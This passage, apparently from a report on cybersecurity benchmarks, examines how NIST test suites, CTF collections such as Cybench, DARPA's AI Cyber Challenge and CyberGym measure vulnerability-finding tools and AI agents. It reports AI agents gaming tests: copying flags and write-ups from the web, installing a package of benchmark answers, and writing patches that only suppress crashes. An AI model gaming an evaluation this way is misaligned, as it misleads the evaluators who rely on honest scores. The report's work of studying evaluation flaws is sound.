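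In 14 of the fixed versions, the condition for running the dangerous line could never be true, so the line was dead code that no input could reach. A tool that ignores dead code treats such a fix as if the line had been deleted. It can therefore earn credit for discrimination without recognising a proper safety check.

Four other bugs ended at the same place in the code, so when a tool reported only that place, the analysts could not tell which bug it had found. On SQLite, Tool K found 26 of the 30 bugs but gave a false alarm on the fixed version of 23 of them, while Tool C found 18 and gave no such false alarms. Delaitre and colleagues advise readers not to draw conclusions from either result.

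NIST added 30 SQL injection flaws to Sakai, a program for managing courses. The flawed code pasted a user's text directly into a database command, while the fixed code called a different function that keeps the text and the command separate. A tool could therefore tell the two versions apart just by checking which function the program called. To test whether tools could detect the flaw itself, NIST should have used the same risky function in both versions and filtered the text properly in the fixed one.

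Injected bugs can also hide one another. If every input that would reach the second bug triggers the first, the program fails before it gets to the second. A static analysis tool may also stop at the first bug. To guard against this, NIST researchers ran the proofs of concept for the existing bugs after adding a new one. If two bugs interfered and the researchers could not easily fix the conflict, they dropped one.

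### Automatic ways to add bugs

Other researchers have tried to produce more realistic bugs in large numbers. The US intelligence research agency IARPA created 7,770 test cases by inserting small pieces of flawed code into 16 open-source programs. The programs were real, but the inserted code was unrelated to their function. A tool could analyse the inserted code almost as a separate program, so the cases kept much of the simplicity of artificial ones.

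EvilCoder, a later system, looks for a path from a source to a sink and then weakens or removes the security check on that path. In the message program from the start of this report, it might delete the comparison with 64. This is a natural way to create a bug, because programmers do forget checks. However, EvilCoder does not produce an input that triggers the bug, so there is no proof that the bug is real. It also uses static analysis to choose where to put the bugs, which may favour tools that work the same way.

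LAVA (Large-scale Automated Vulnerability Addition) does supply a triggering input. It runs the program and tracks each part of the input to find data that the program has read but does not use to decide what to do next. It then looks for a later operation that this data could disrupt, such as a write to memory, and changes the code so that the data affects the operation. Suppose each message in the message program also had an unused four-byte field. LAVA could make the program write to the wrong place in memory whenever that field held one particular value.

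A random message would have about a one in four billion chance of triggering this bug, so a simple fuzzer would probably never find it. But someone reading the code might wonder why an otherwise unused field affects a memory address. LAVA can add thousands of bugs in minutes, and Delaitre and colleagues consider it well suited to testing fuzzers and to CTF competitions. They also note that it changes the flow of data in a somewhat unrealistic way. An AI code auditor might notice the odd code without being any better at finding natural bugs.

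Language models can now help write the injected bugs. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) used this approach to put several vulnerabilities into code from GitHub, and warns that sudden changes of style may reveal the bugs. Its scoring also relies on the original code having no vulnerabilities. If a model finds a real flaw that was already there, the report counts as a false alarm, which can happen more often with models that are better at finding real flaws.

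### Programs built for competitions

The programs from DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge are artificial but much more elaborate than Juliet's. They come with extensive tests of normal behaviour, inputs that trigger the bugs, and patches. For SATE VI, Delaitre and colleagues examined 111 of the bugs, most of them buffer errors. Eight tools found at least one, and on average these eight found 17% of the simple bugs, 4% of the medium ones and 1% of the complex ones.

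On buffer errors alone, the same eight tools found an average of 6%, fairly close to their 9% on the existing buffer errors in Wireshark. Bugs carefully made by hand can therefore be about as hard for static tools to find as real ones, at least for buffer errors, though some may have been hard to find for an unrelated reason, such as the programs' unusual memory functions. The ranking changed here too. Tool C, which had the highest recall on Wireshark, found only 5% of the sampled bugs.

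#### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, returned to real software. Seven teams built systems to find and patch flaws in open-source C and Java projects without human help. The final lasted about 143 hours, and each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study written with the organisers, counts 63 flaws in the scored projects. The organisers made most of them by hand, using old vulnerabilities as inspiration, to keep the answers out of the models' training data.

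Together, the teams found 54 of the 63 flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives lower percentages, 77% and 61%, because it divides the same results by 70 known flaws. In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams found 22 injected flaws and patched 15, according to DARPA (2024).

The systems also found vulnerabilities that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these in the final and 11 patches for them, while Zhang, Park and colleagues later counted 25 vulnerabilities and 12 patches. In the semifinal, the systems had found only one, in SQLite. These discoveries are good evidence that the systems could find natural flaws, but we can't calculate recall from them.

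Zhang, Park and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer, without a language model, on the same 63 flaws and found 34. It found 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The organisers had deliberately made many of the C flaws easy to trigger, because they wanted to test patching and the sorting of duplicates. The teams' systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, which is a better measure of what the language models added than the 86%.

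For 15 of these 22 flaws, the system was shown a recent change to the code and had to judge whether the change had introduced a flaw. The changes with planted flaws ranged from 163 to 1,407 lines. The task is realistic because developers need to check new code, but it is easier than searching an entire project, so a score for it should not be used as a measure of unguided discovery.

Some familiar problems with injected bugs recurred. At least three of the flaws were backdoors with the word "flag" in the code, and a system could fix them by deleting them. Five others were the same buffer error at different places in one function, so some systems repaired them all with one patch. In PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, one flaw made the program hang so often that fuzzers couldn't reach two others.

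The final scores also depended heavily on engineering. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, and Trail of Bits came second with 219.4. Zhang, Park and colleagues attribute most of the gaps between teams to how reliable their systems were. One Wireshark task needed about a terabyte of disk space, which may be why two strong systems stopped scoring. A low score therefore does not show that the underlying model was unable to find the flaws, although reliability matters to anyone who wants to use such a system.

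Automatic tests were also not enough to judge the patches. When Zhang, Park and colleagues tried Claude Code on the same flaws, 53 of its patches passed every automatic test, but experts rejected 20 of them. Some of the rejected patches only prevented the particular crash, and others changed the program's behavior in ways that its tests did not cover.

### What artificial tests do well

Artificial programs are still the best choice when an evaluator needs a complete answer key. For example, some developers claim that their static analysis tools report every flaw of certain types, though with more false alarms. To check this claim, the evaluator needs a list of every such flaw in the test software, and no large real program comes with one. NIST used Juliet for this purpose in SATE VI. One tool, Frama-C, passed a check that covered 18,826 flawed places in the code, after NIST made allowances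 for errors in Juliet's answer key.

Artificial tests can also be written to differ in only one respect. Kratkiewicz and Lippmann, whose work Delaitre and colleagues describe, wrote 291 small C programs to test the detection of buffer overflows. Each came in four versions: one with no overflow, and three that wrote just past the end of the buffer, moderately far past it or very far past it. If a tool finds only the large overflows, its makers know what to improve. Juliet's patterns can similarly reveal that a tool follows data within one function but loses track of it between two.

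Small differences in detection rate are easier to measure with a large number of test cases. With the 40 tasks of *BountyBench*, a detection rate of 12.5% had a confidence interval from about 5% to 26%. With 1,000 independent test cases, the interval would run from about 10.5% to 14.5%. This calculation would not apply to a thousand copies of five templates, because those cases would not be independent.

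The greatest advantage of artificial tests for evaluating AI code auditors may be that evaluators can keep making new ones. This matters because a model's training data may include any published vulnerability, but can't include a program written after the model was trained. OWASP designed its benchmark so that each version could have completely different test cases. Delaitre and colleagues suggest using language models to write artificial programs that are more realistic than Juliet's, and to produce different versions of a program that behave the same way. An evaluator could then see whether a tool still finds a flaw when only the surrounding code has changed.

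Evaluators can also use artificial or injected flaws for some questions and ordinary software for others. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) similarly uses a controlled benchmark of known vulnerabilities to measure how many flaws a system finds, and recent real projects to measure how many of the system's reports are wrong.

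## Tests built from capture-the-flag challenges

A flag is either right or wrong, so a computer can grade a CTF challenge immediately, but NIST's analysts had to judge the warnings from static analysis tools by hand.

Organisers around the world also hold hundreds of CTF contests a year, so evaluators had plenty of puzzles and could look up how quickly people had solved them. These advantages made CTFs the first standard test of AI hacking skill. Two early collections were InterCode-CTF, drawn from a contest for high-school students, and NYU CTF Bench, drawn from a university-level one. AI companies adopted the method too, and CTF-style challenges were still central to Anthropic's cybersecurity tests of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

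### Cybench

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known collection and is harder than those two. It has 40 challenges from four professional-level contests, covering web security, cryptography, reverse engineering (working out what a finished program does without its source code), forensics, exploitation and a miscellaneous group. The researchers wrote a solution script for each challenge to prove it could be solved.

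In a challenge called MOTP, a website asks for a username, a password and one-time codes. The agent receives eight files, including the site's source code. One file leaks the username and password, and another checks the codes incorrectly. The files contain only a dummy flag, so the agent must use both flaws against the running site to get the real one.

*Cybench* measures a challenge's difficulty by its first-solve time, the time the first human team took to solve it in the original contest. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. In 2024 the best of eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved seven of the 40 challenges (17.5%) with one attempt at each. Without extra guidance, no model solved a challenge with a first-solve time of more than 11 minutes.

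First-solve time was therefore a good guide to which challenges were hard for those models. But it records only the fastest team's time, so a typical specialist might need much longer, and stronger entrants will produce shorter times. Anthropic instead estimates how long one person would need, though it calls its estimates very rough. The UK's AI Security Institute also uses human working times to track the progress of AI models.

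Scoring by flags alone gives no credit for partial progress, so Zhang, Perry and colleagues also divided each challenge into smaller questions. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 10% of the challenges but answered 46.8% of these questions correctly, more than any other model. But the questions can give away answers. In one run on MOTP, GPT-4o failed to name the file with the faulty check. The file's name appeared in the next question, and the model then got the flag.

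### From 17.5% to 100%

Scores rose slowly at first, and in April 2025 the best result on Princeton HAL's *Cybench Leaderboard* was 25%. By the end of September, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reached 55% on the official leaderboard, according to TakeOverBench, a website that republishes the figures.

Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) gives the same model 76.5%, because it counts a challenge as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, had scored 35.9% under the same rule. Anthropic later reported an average of 60% for single attempts by Sonnet 4.5. All three figures for Sonnet 4.5 can be correct, but a reader who compared one company's 76.5% with another's 55% could wrongly infer progress.

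The table shows scores for single attempts. The middle column starts with the original *Cybench* result on all 40 challenges, followed by results on 37 of them that Anthropic published in February 2026. The last column gives results on 35 challenges from Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks. The figures in that column come from *Section 3*, an online summary of the card's cybersecurity section.

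| Model | Earlier score | Score in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | 100% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | | 100% |

The system card confirms the widely repeated claim about Mythos Preview and reports an even stronger result. Anthropic ran 35 of the benchmark's 40 challenges ten times each, and the model succeeded every time. Anthropic left out the other five because of problems with its infrastructure. If the model had failed all five, it would still have scored 87.5%. In the card, Anthropic also calls the benchmark "no longer sufficiently informative" about the abilities of leading models.

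But *Cybench* was already saturated before Mythos Preview. Anthropic said so in February, when Opus 4.6 scored 93%. In the April report, Opus 4.6 scored 100% and Opus 4.5 had gained ten points, although neither model had changed. Anthropic had dropped two more challenges and discovered that its grader was marking some correct submissions as wrong, so somebody needs to check the grading even when a test's answers are unambiguous.

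Saturation can hide large differences between models. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview have the same score on *Cybench*. But when Carlini and colleagues asked both to exploit known flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, Opus 4.6 produced only two working exploits in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181. Epoch AI argues that nearly saturated tests also led people to underestimate how much better Mythos Preview was than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at writing exploits. OpenAI's own set of professional-level CTFs was nearly saturated too, with GPT-5.5 solving 96.3% of it within 12 attempts, according to the newsletter writer Mikhail Doroshenko.

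CTFs were most useful for testing how dangerous models were while models still failed them. Anthropic reasoned that a model unable to solve its exploitation challenges was unlikely to carry out attacks alone or to be much help to experts. Failure was therefore evidence that the model was fairly safe to release, at least if the testers had helped it do its best. A model that solves every challenge might be slightly or far more capable than the test requires, and testers can't tell which from its score.

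### What a flag leaves out

A CTF challenge is known in advance to contain a flaw that somebody has exploited, so the agent never has to decide that code is sound, and it can keep looking after a human auditor would reasonably have stopped. CTF scores, like scores on the Detect tasks in *BountyBench*, therefore don't measure how often an agent raises false alarms on ordinary software.

The targets are small. MOTP has only eight files, which fit easily in a model's context window, so the agent can read them all before it tries anything. In a large project, much of the work is deciding where to look.

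Mistakes also carry very little penalty. A wrong flag in *Cybench* ends the attempt but scores no worse than giving up, and a tester who allows 10 or 30 attempts counts only the successes. Outside a test, a failed attack may alert the target's security staff.

Capturing a flag can also require skills that have little to do with finding flaws in source code. In one *Cybench* challenge, the agent had to analyse recorded network traffic, extract malware from it, and then decompile and decrypt that malware. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this in 38 minutes, and Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would have needed at least an hour. A company that wants a model to check its code before release will learn little from this result.

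### Old challenges and live contests

After a contest, players often publish write-ups explaining how they solved each challenge. A model may have seen these in training, and an agent with internet access can look them up. *Cybench* cites an early warning from NYU CTF Bench, where a version of Claude 3 beat the median human score on the 2022 final but scored no points on the 2023 final, which took place after the model's training data ended.

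*CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) avoided this problem by testing agents in live contests. Entering each agent as a separate team would have distorted the contest's rankings. If the agents had shared one account, a challenge solved by one would have appeared solved to all of them. CTFusion therefore connects the agents to the contest through a relay, which presents them to the organisers as a single team but keeps a separate record for each agent. The relay forwards only the first correct flag for each challenge and checks the others itself.

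The researchers entered five live contests in 2025 with six agents, made by running each of three models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) in two agent programs, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER. They also tested the agents on 180 old challenges from NYU CTF Bench. Each agent had three attempts per challenge and could spend about $3 on each attempt. All six agents did better on the old challenges, solving 14.4% of them on average, compared with 6.3% of the live ones.

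#### How much of the gap is difficulty?

The live challenges may simply have been harder. Lee and colleagues compared the contests using weights from CTFtime, a website that ranks teams. The weights, which depend on who took part and how the community voted, averaged 39.6 for the live contests and 31.6 for the old ones. This suggests the live contests were somewhat harder.

But these weights are a poor guide to what is hard for an AI agent. UIUCTF had the highest weight of the five live contests, 69.35, and all six combinations solved enough challenges to earn a place in its rankings. CubeCTF had a weight of only 24.71, yet two of the six did not. We therefore can't use the difference in average weight to estimate how much of the gap to expect from difficulty alone.

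Another experiment gives a rough idea of how much contamination matters. Lee and colleagues told D-CIPHER to rely only on its own reasoning and not on prior knowledge of the challenge. Its average score on the old challenges with GPT-4.1 and Gemini fell from 13.6% to 9.7%, compared with about 5.4% for the same two models in the live contests. Taken at face value, the instruction removed nearly half of the gap between the old challenges and the live contests. However, a model can't reliably ignore what it has learned, and the instruction may also have discouraged it from using legitimate knowledge. Lee and colleagues call their evidence for contamination suggestive rather than conclusive, and difficulty could still explain much of the gap.

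#### Adding web search

The evidence of copying is much stronger. When Lee and colleagues gave D-CIPHER a web search tool and told it to search first, its score on the old challenges rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. The run records contained 71 cases of cheating. In 63, the agent copied the flag from an outside source, and in the other eight it used a published write-up. In one case it installed a software package containing the answers to the whole benchmark.

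The increase is about 62 extra solutions across the three models, so copying could account for all of it. Human players also search the web during contests, usually for general techniques, and a test without search can't measure how well an agent would do that. Testers can leave search on during a live contest, because there should be no write-ups to find. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has found cheating in *Cybench* runs too.

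Because a live contest happens only once, it is hard to compare models over time. A model released in December can't enter a July contest under the same conditions. Lee and colleagues also could not repeat their live runs often enough to calculate reliable confidence intervals. The difference between their results on old and live challenges is more useful than the 6.3%, which is a poor guide to current agents because the models were old by the time the paper appeared and the $3 limit was tight.

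Old challenges can also stop working. Lee and colleagues identified problems in 26 of the 210 challenges in NYU CTF Bench, and five had lost files that nobody could replace. An evaluator who doesn't notice that a challenge is broken will count it as a failure by the model. *Cybench* guards against this by including solution scripts.

### How agents got their flags

An agent can also get a flag without cheating or attacking the target, if the challenge's makers left the flag in plain view. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined the records of 1,435 attempts at 240 challenges from four collections, one of them *Cybench*. The attempts were made by six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The researchers used two language models to label each step of an attempt, then checked for a real attack on the target before the flag appeared.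 Human researchers reviewed a sample and agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that a solution was genuine.

The agents recovered 1,056 flags:

| How the agent got the flag | Share of flags |
|---|---|
| It carried out an attack on the target | 72.9% |
| It worked out the flag by reasoning, which people then verified | 10.9% |
| Neither | 16.2% |

The flag was exposed in 151 of the cases in the last row, and only 17 involved memory or an outside source. Contamination could still be common, because a case where a model remembers a write-up and carries out the attack it describes is counted in the first row.

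If only executed attacks count, every model's score falls by 17.4% to 22.6%, and the order of the models changes. This rule is rather strict, since working out a flag by reasoning can be a valid solution. But even if those solutions count, about one flag in six comes with no evidence of the skill the challenge was supposed to test.

*Cybench* had the highest share of unsupported flags, 31%. On its hardest challenge, which took the first human team almost 25 hours, all six models got the flag without carrying out the intended attack, because the flag was exposed. The exposure may depend on how an evaluator sets up the challenge, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's perfect scores came from shortcuts, though counting flags can't rule that out.

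The agents also recovered the flag in only about 36% of their *Cybench* runs, a few months after Anthropic had reported 100% on most of the same challenges. Milner and colleagues used the D-CIPHER program and limited each attempt to $3, and in at least one run the agent could not reach its target. *Cybench* is therefore saturated for a strong model with good tools and enough money, but a poor setup can still produce a low score.

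### Patched twins for the XBOW challenges

Testers can use a CTF collection to count false alarms if it includes programs without the flaw. XBOW, a company that develops an AI tool for attacking running applications, released 104 small web applications in 2024, mostly in Python and PHP. Each has at least one vulnerability and a flag. Some of the flaws let one user reach another user's data, a problem that is common in practice but that earlier benchmarks had largely left out.

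ZeroPath's *Towards Actual SAST Benchmarks* (2024) describes a modified version of the challenges for tools that read source code. ZeroPath made a second copy of each application with a deliberately tricky patch and ran the tools on both copies. An evaluator can calculate a discrimination rate from the results. ZeroPath mentions 25 challenges when describing the patches, so the patched copies may not cover the whole collection. If there are only 25, a tool that raises no false alarms on them could still have an underlying false-alarm rate of about 11%.

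ZeroPath also removed hints. XBOW had expected its own tool to work without the source code, so file names, comments and settings often named the flaw. The web pages also contained hints, such as the application name "IDOR Eats", which includes the abbreviation for the type of flaw in that application. ZeroPath deleted the challenge descriptions and renamed many files, but it left some function names and web addresses that named the flaw, such as "/sqli" for SQL injection.

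ZeroPath, which sells an AI-based static analysis tool, reports that the tool did very well on this test. It argues that the leftover names did not help much because they appear in both copies, so a tool that relied on them would have flagged the patched copy too. This is a good argument against the simplest kind of cheating, but the names could still help. If a name points to SQL injection, the tool only has to determine whether the protection works, which is much easier than searching for an unknown flaw. A fairer test would remove the remaining names and be run by someone other than a vendor.

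## Tests built from past real vulnerabilities

When programmers fix a security flaw in published software, evaluators get a pair of programs, one with the flaw and one with it fixed. Unlike the flaws in CTF challenges, these flaws are accidental and come from software that people use. But somebody has already found them all, and the answers are public.

### NIST's program pairs

NIST first used such pairs in its third exercise, SATE 2010. Okun, Delaitre and Black (2011) spent several weeks choosing the programs from dozens of candidates, as they explain in *Report on the Third Static Analysis Tool Exposition (SATE 2010)*. They wanted an old version with many published CVEs and a newer version that fixed most of them but had a similar structure. These aims conflict because the more flaws programmers fix between two versions, the more likely they are to have redesigned the program as well.

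The researchers chose three pairs: Wireshark with 24 CVEs, the Chrome browser with nine, and Tomcat, a Java web server, with 26. A CVE entry often doesn't give the flaw's location in the code, so they searched bug trackers and patches and compared the two versions in each pair file by file. They tried to record three kinds of location for each flaw: where programmers fixed it, where the bad data causes harm, and points on the path between them.

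One Wireshark flaw shows why a single location is not enough to identify a vulnerability. The program's list of encryption protocol names had no entry for TLS 1.2. The patch added the entry, but the fault occurred far away in the code, where the program tried to look it up. A tool that warned about the lookup would be right, even though the patch did not change that line.

The tools matched four of the 26 Tomcat CVEs and none of the 33 in Wireshark and Chrome. All four were cross-site scripting flaws, in which a website displays text from a user without first making it safe. For one of the four, the tool gave the same warning on the fixed version because it did not recognise the code that made the text safe.

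Some of the misses had little to do with what the tools could detect. One tool missed a Wireshark flaw under a short time limit but found it with more time. Not every tool ran on these programs, and Okun and colleagues may have overlooked some matching warnings. Other flaws were a poor fit for static analysis of any kind. For example, one of the Tomcat CVEs was a default setting that allowed weak encryption.

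### Two larger studies of static tools

*An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers* (Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner, 2022) tested five free tools and one commercial one on many more programs, 27 in all, with 192 known vulnerabilities. Of these, 111 came from Magma, a collection built to test fuzzers by putting old flaws back into recent versions of programs. The other 81 were in old versions of FFmpeg and of Binutils, a set of tools for handling compiled programs.

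The researchers checked whether each tool flagged the right function rather than the right line, because static tools tend to mark where a flaw takes effect, while CVE reports often describe its cause. This was a reasonable compromise, since the cause and the effect were in the same function for 92% of the vulnerabilities on average in the Magma programs.

They then applied four scoring rules to the same results. The commercial tool was the best single tool under all four.

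| What counts as finding a vulnerability | Missed by the best tool | Missed by the best combination |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging at least one affected function | 47% | 30% |
| Flagging at least one, with the right class of weakness | 70% | 57% |
| Flagging every affected function | 64% | 43% |
| Flagging every one, with the right class | 80% | 69% |

The best tool's recall is therefore 53% or 20%, depending on the rule. Even the higher figure is well below what such tools achieve on artificial code. In earlier research, for example, the free tool Infer found an average of 79% of the flaws in four categories of Juliet, but it was one of the three weakest tools on these real programs.

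Combining tools uncovered more vulnerabilities but also flagged many more functions. The collection had 55,203 functions, of which only 223 contained one of the known vulnerabilities. Under the most generous rule, the best combination found 34 more vulnerabilities than the commercial tool alone, and the share of functions flagged rose by 15 percentage points. That is about 8,300 extra functions, or more than 240 for each additional vulnerability.

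The ranking of the free tools is less reliable. Flawfinder, which only searches for suspicious patterns in the text, found about as many vulnerabilities as the much more sophisticated CodeQL under the first two rules. But CodeQL had produced no results for Binutils after two weeks, so Lipp and colleagues counted all 59 of the vulnerabilities in Binutils as missed. That scoring is fair to a buyer who needs a tool that finishes, but the similar totals aren't evidence that searching for text patterns works as well as following data through a program.

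#### The same tools on artificial and real Java code

In *Comparison and Evaluation on Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools for Java*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested seven free tools on the artificial programs of the OWASP Benchmark and on 165 CVEs from real open-source Java programs, each with a vulnerable version and a patched one. Building the CVE collection took 13.5 person-months, and checking the locations of the flaws took three more.

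In the table, a tool finds a CVE if it flags an affected method (Java's term for a function) and names the right type of weakness. The last column leaves out the CVEs that the tool also reported in the patched version.

| Tool | F1 on the OWASP Benchmark | CVEs found, of 165 | Found, and not reported after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 84.4% | 1 | 0 |
| SpotBugs with FindSecurityBugs | 82.8% | 17 | 1 |
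| Semgrep | 79.8% | 9 | 5 |
| CodeQL | 49.0% | 11 | 6 |
| Horusec | 29.7% | 21 | 15 |
| SonarQube | 27.0% | 9 | 4 |
| Insider | 13.9% | 4 | 0 |

A buyer who relied on the OWASP Benchmark would have picked Contrast, which found one real vulnerability and still reported it after the code was fixed. SpotBugs did fairly well on the vulnerable versions but rarely distinguished them from the patched ones. Horusec ranked near the bottom on the benchmark's artificial code but did best on real code.

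The seven tools together found 48 of the 165 CVEs. Li and colleagues attribute at least 90 of the 117 misses to inadequate rules. They compare two flaws of the same type, in which an attacker can choose which file a program opens. In the OWASP case, the program reads a cookie and uses its value in a file name a few lines later. In the real case, one method stores the user's path without checking it properly, and a separate method uses it later. A tool that follows data only within one method will find the first flaw but miss the second.

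The counts depend on the scoring rule here too. If a warning of any type anywhere in an affected file counts as a detection, Semgrep's total rises from nine to 60. Many of the extra matches are probably coincidences, since a long file can contain many warnings.

### CyberGym

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for AI agents, avoids the problem of matching warnings to flaws by requiring the agent to produce an input that makes the program crash. It has 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects, while earlier collections of real vulnerabilities such as CVE-Bench had as few as 40.

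The vulnerabilities come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that has been fuzzing important open-source projects continuously since 2016. It builds each program with sanitizers, extra checks that stop the program with an error report when it misuses memory. When an input causes a crash, OSS-Fuzz saves the input, notifies the developers and keeps testing until the crash no longer occurs. The researchers searched the changes made in the day before the crash stopped for the one that fixed the flaw. They had GPT-4.1 turn the programmers' note on that change into a description of the vulnerability, and they dropped cases where the note was too vague or covered several problems.

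An agent's attempt at a task goes like this:

1. The agent receives the source code from just before the fix and the description, which has a median length of 24 words.
2. It searches the code, typically hundreds of thousands of lines, and writes an input that should trigger the flaw.
3. It tries the input on a running copy of the old program, reads the output and revises the input if necessary.
4. The grader runs the input on both versions. The agent succeeds if the input crashes the old version but not the fixed one.

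The fixed version is there to check that the agent has triggered the right flaw. In the researchers' experiments, 759 inputs crashed the fixed version too. Some of these exposed incomplete fixes, and others led to nine previously unreported vulnerabilities. An agent that finds a new vulnerability by accident fails the task, even though the finding is valuable.

#### From about 20% to 83%

Claude Sonnet 4 had the best result on all 1,507 tasks in the original paper, at 17.9%. GPT-5 reached 22.0% on a random sample of 300 tasks when it could reason at length before acting. In April 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reported much higher scores, with one attempt per task.

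| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | 17.9% |
| GPT-5, 300 tasks (2025) | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 83.1% |

*CyberGym* distinguished Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview when *Cybench* no longer could. Its large number of tasks also makes its scores more precise. If the tasks were independent, the 95% confidence interval around the 83.1% score would run from about 81% to 85%. The true interval is somewhat wider because ten projects supply more than a third of the tasks.

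Better models account for only part of the rise from 22% to 83%. Wang and colleagues limited each agent to 100 steps, while Anthropic used its own set-up. Running the whole benchmark under Wang and colleagues' limit, without extended reasoning, cost about $3,000, or $2 a task. The rise from 51% to 83.1% between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview is better evidence of progress, because one company reported both figures.

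Scores on *CyberGym* can't rise much further. A model that starts from 83.1% can gain at most 17 points, and some of the remaining tasks may be faulty. When people checked a sample of 300 tasks, about 4% fell short of the researchers' own standard for descriptions. Epoch AI describes Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, as a modest improvement on cybersecurity benchmarks, but a modest gain on a benchmark this close to saturation is weak evidence of how much more capable the newest models are.

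#### Why a high score is not a discovery rate

The description in each task gives the approximate location, type and cause of the flaw. One description gives the function that reads a certain image format and the part of the file that has to be too short. Constructing an image file that is valid except for that defect is still hard, but the agent doesn't have to discover that the function is faulty.

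*CyberGym* also has a version of the tasks without the description. GPT-4.1 triggered the intended flaw in 3.5% of these, compared with about 9% when it had the description. It did much better when it also got a record of where the program crashed, and better still with the patch.

Reproduction is still worth measuring because it takes skill and both attackers and maintainers use it. Earlier research cited by Wang and colleagues found that security experts need about five hours to reproduce a vulnerability from a public report. *ExploitGym* (2026) tests exploitation separately, with 898 tasks.

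Wang and colleagues argue that their reproduction score also predicts how well an agent discovers vulnerabilities. They ran two models on the current versions of 431 projects without giving them any vulnerability descriptions. GPT-5, which was also better at reproduction, found 22 previously unknown vulnerabilities, while GPT-4.1 found seven. This supports their argument, but two models are too few to establish how closely the two skills are related.

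### CyberGym-E2E

In June 2026 many of the same researchers published *CyberGym-E2E*, a test that includes discovery (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026). It uses 920 vulnerabilities from 139 projects, again taken from OSS-Fuzz. In the main version, the agent gets the code and the tools to build the program, but no description of a vulnerability. It has to find one, write an input that triggers it and repair the code. In an easier version, the agent gets the crashing input and the error report and only has to write the patch.

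The grader first checks that the agent's input crashes the original program and that the patch stops this crash. It then runs the project's tests to check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. An agent that passes these checks has succeeded, whichever vulnerability it found. Finally, the grader checks whether the patch also stops the crash from the original OSS-Fuzz input. If it does, this indicates that the agent found the vulnerability on record.

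Each agent had 90 minutes and $10 per task, except in the last row, where the researchers removed the spending limit.

| Model | Patch only | Found and fixed any vulnerability | Found and fixed the one on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no spending limit | 85.8% | 62.6% | 26.2% |

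GPT-5.4 found and fixed at least one crash-causing flaw in 65.9% of the old programs. This is not recall, because an old version of a large program may contain many such flaws and the agent needs only one. The 22.2% is closer to the chance of finding a particular vulnerability, but it is probably too low, since an agent can stop after its first success and never look for the one on record. Shi and colleagues suggest asking agents to find as many vulnerabilities as they can, which would give a fairer estimate.

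The spending limit affected the models' ranking as well as their scores. Opus 4.6 was last of the three models with $10 per task, but without the limit it came close to GPT-5.4 at finding any vulnerability and scored highest at finding the recorded one. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had reached the limit in more than half its runs on an earlier set of 615 tasks. Testers who want to measure the most a model can do should remove the limit, while a buyer with a fixed budget may prefer to keep it.

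The paper states that the agents got no description of the vulnerability, but its account of a typical successful run begins with the agent picking out function names and file paths from "the vulnerability description". If the agents had a description, the test would be closer to reproduction. The scores suggest that they did not, because agents with one would be unlikely to fix a different vulnerability so often.

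The grader also accepts some patches that a maintainer would reject. Shi and colleagues found that a small share of the successful patches only added a check where the program crashed and left the underlying mistake in the code. As with the Detect tasks in *BountyBench*, the score doesn't show how many false alarms to expect.

### What the record leaves out

Fuzzers found every vulnerability in *CyberGym* and *CyberGym-E2E*. Some took a long time to find, since fuzzers need a median of 324 days to expose a flaw in OSS-Fuzz projects, according to research cited by Wang and colleagues. But a flaw that fuzzers never find can't enter either collection through OSS-Fuzz. Mythos Preview discovered a flaw in FFmpeg that every fuzzer had missed. Such discoveries make AI code auditors interesting, but a test built from OSS-Fuzz's record can't measure how often they happen.

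The sanitizers narrow the selection further, because they mainly detect misuse of memory. Such flaws account for more than 70% of the most severe vulnerabilities in reports from Google, Microsoft and Mozilla. But those companies make browsers and operating systems, and memory flaws occur mainly in programs written in C and C++. A business that runs web applications in Java or Python mostly faces other kinds of flaws.

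The flaw in Lunary that let users delete other organisations' projects would never have entered this record, because it didn't make the program crash or misuse memory. Recognising the flaw requires knowing who should be allowed to delete a project. A sanitizer can't detect such access-control flaws or other errors in a program's logic. The bounties in *BountyBench* cover nine of the ten categories on OWASP's list of the most important risks to web applications.

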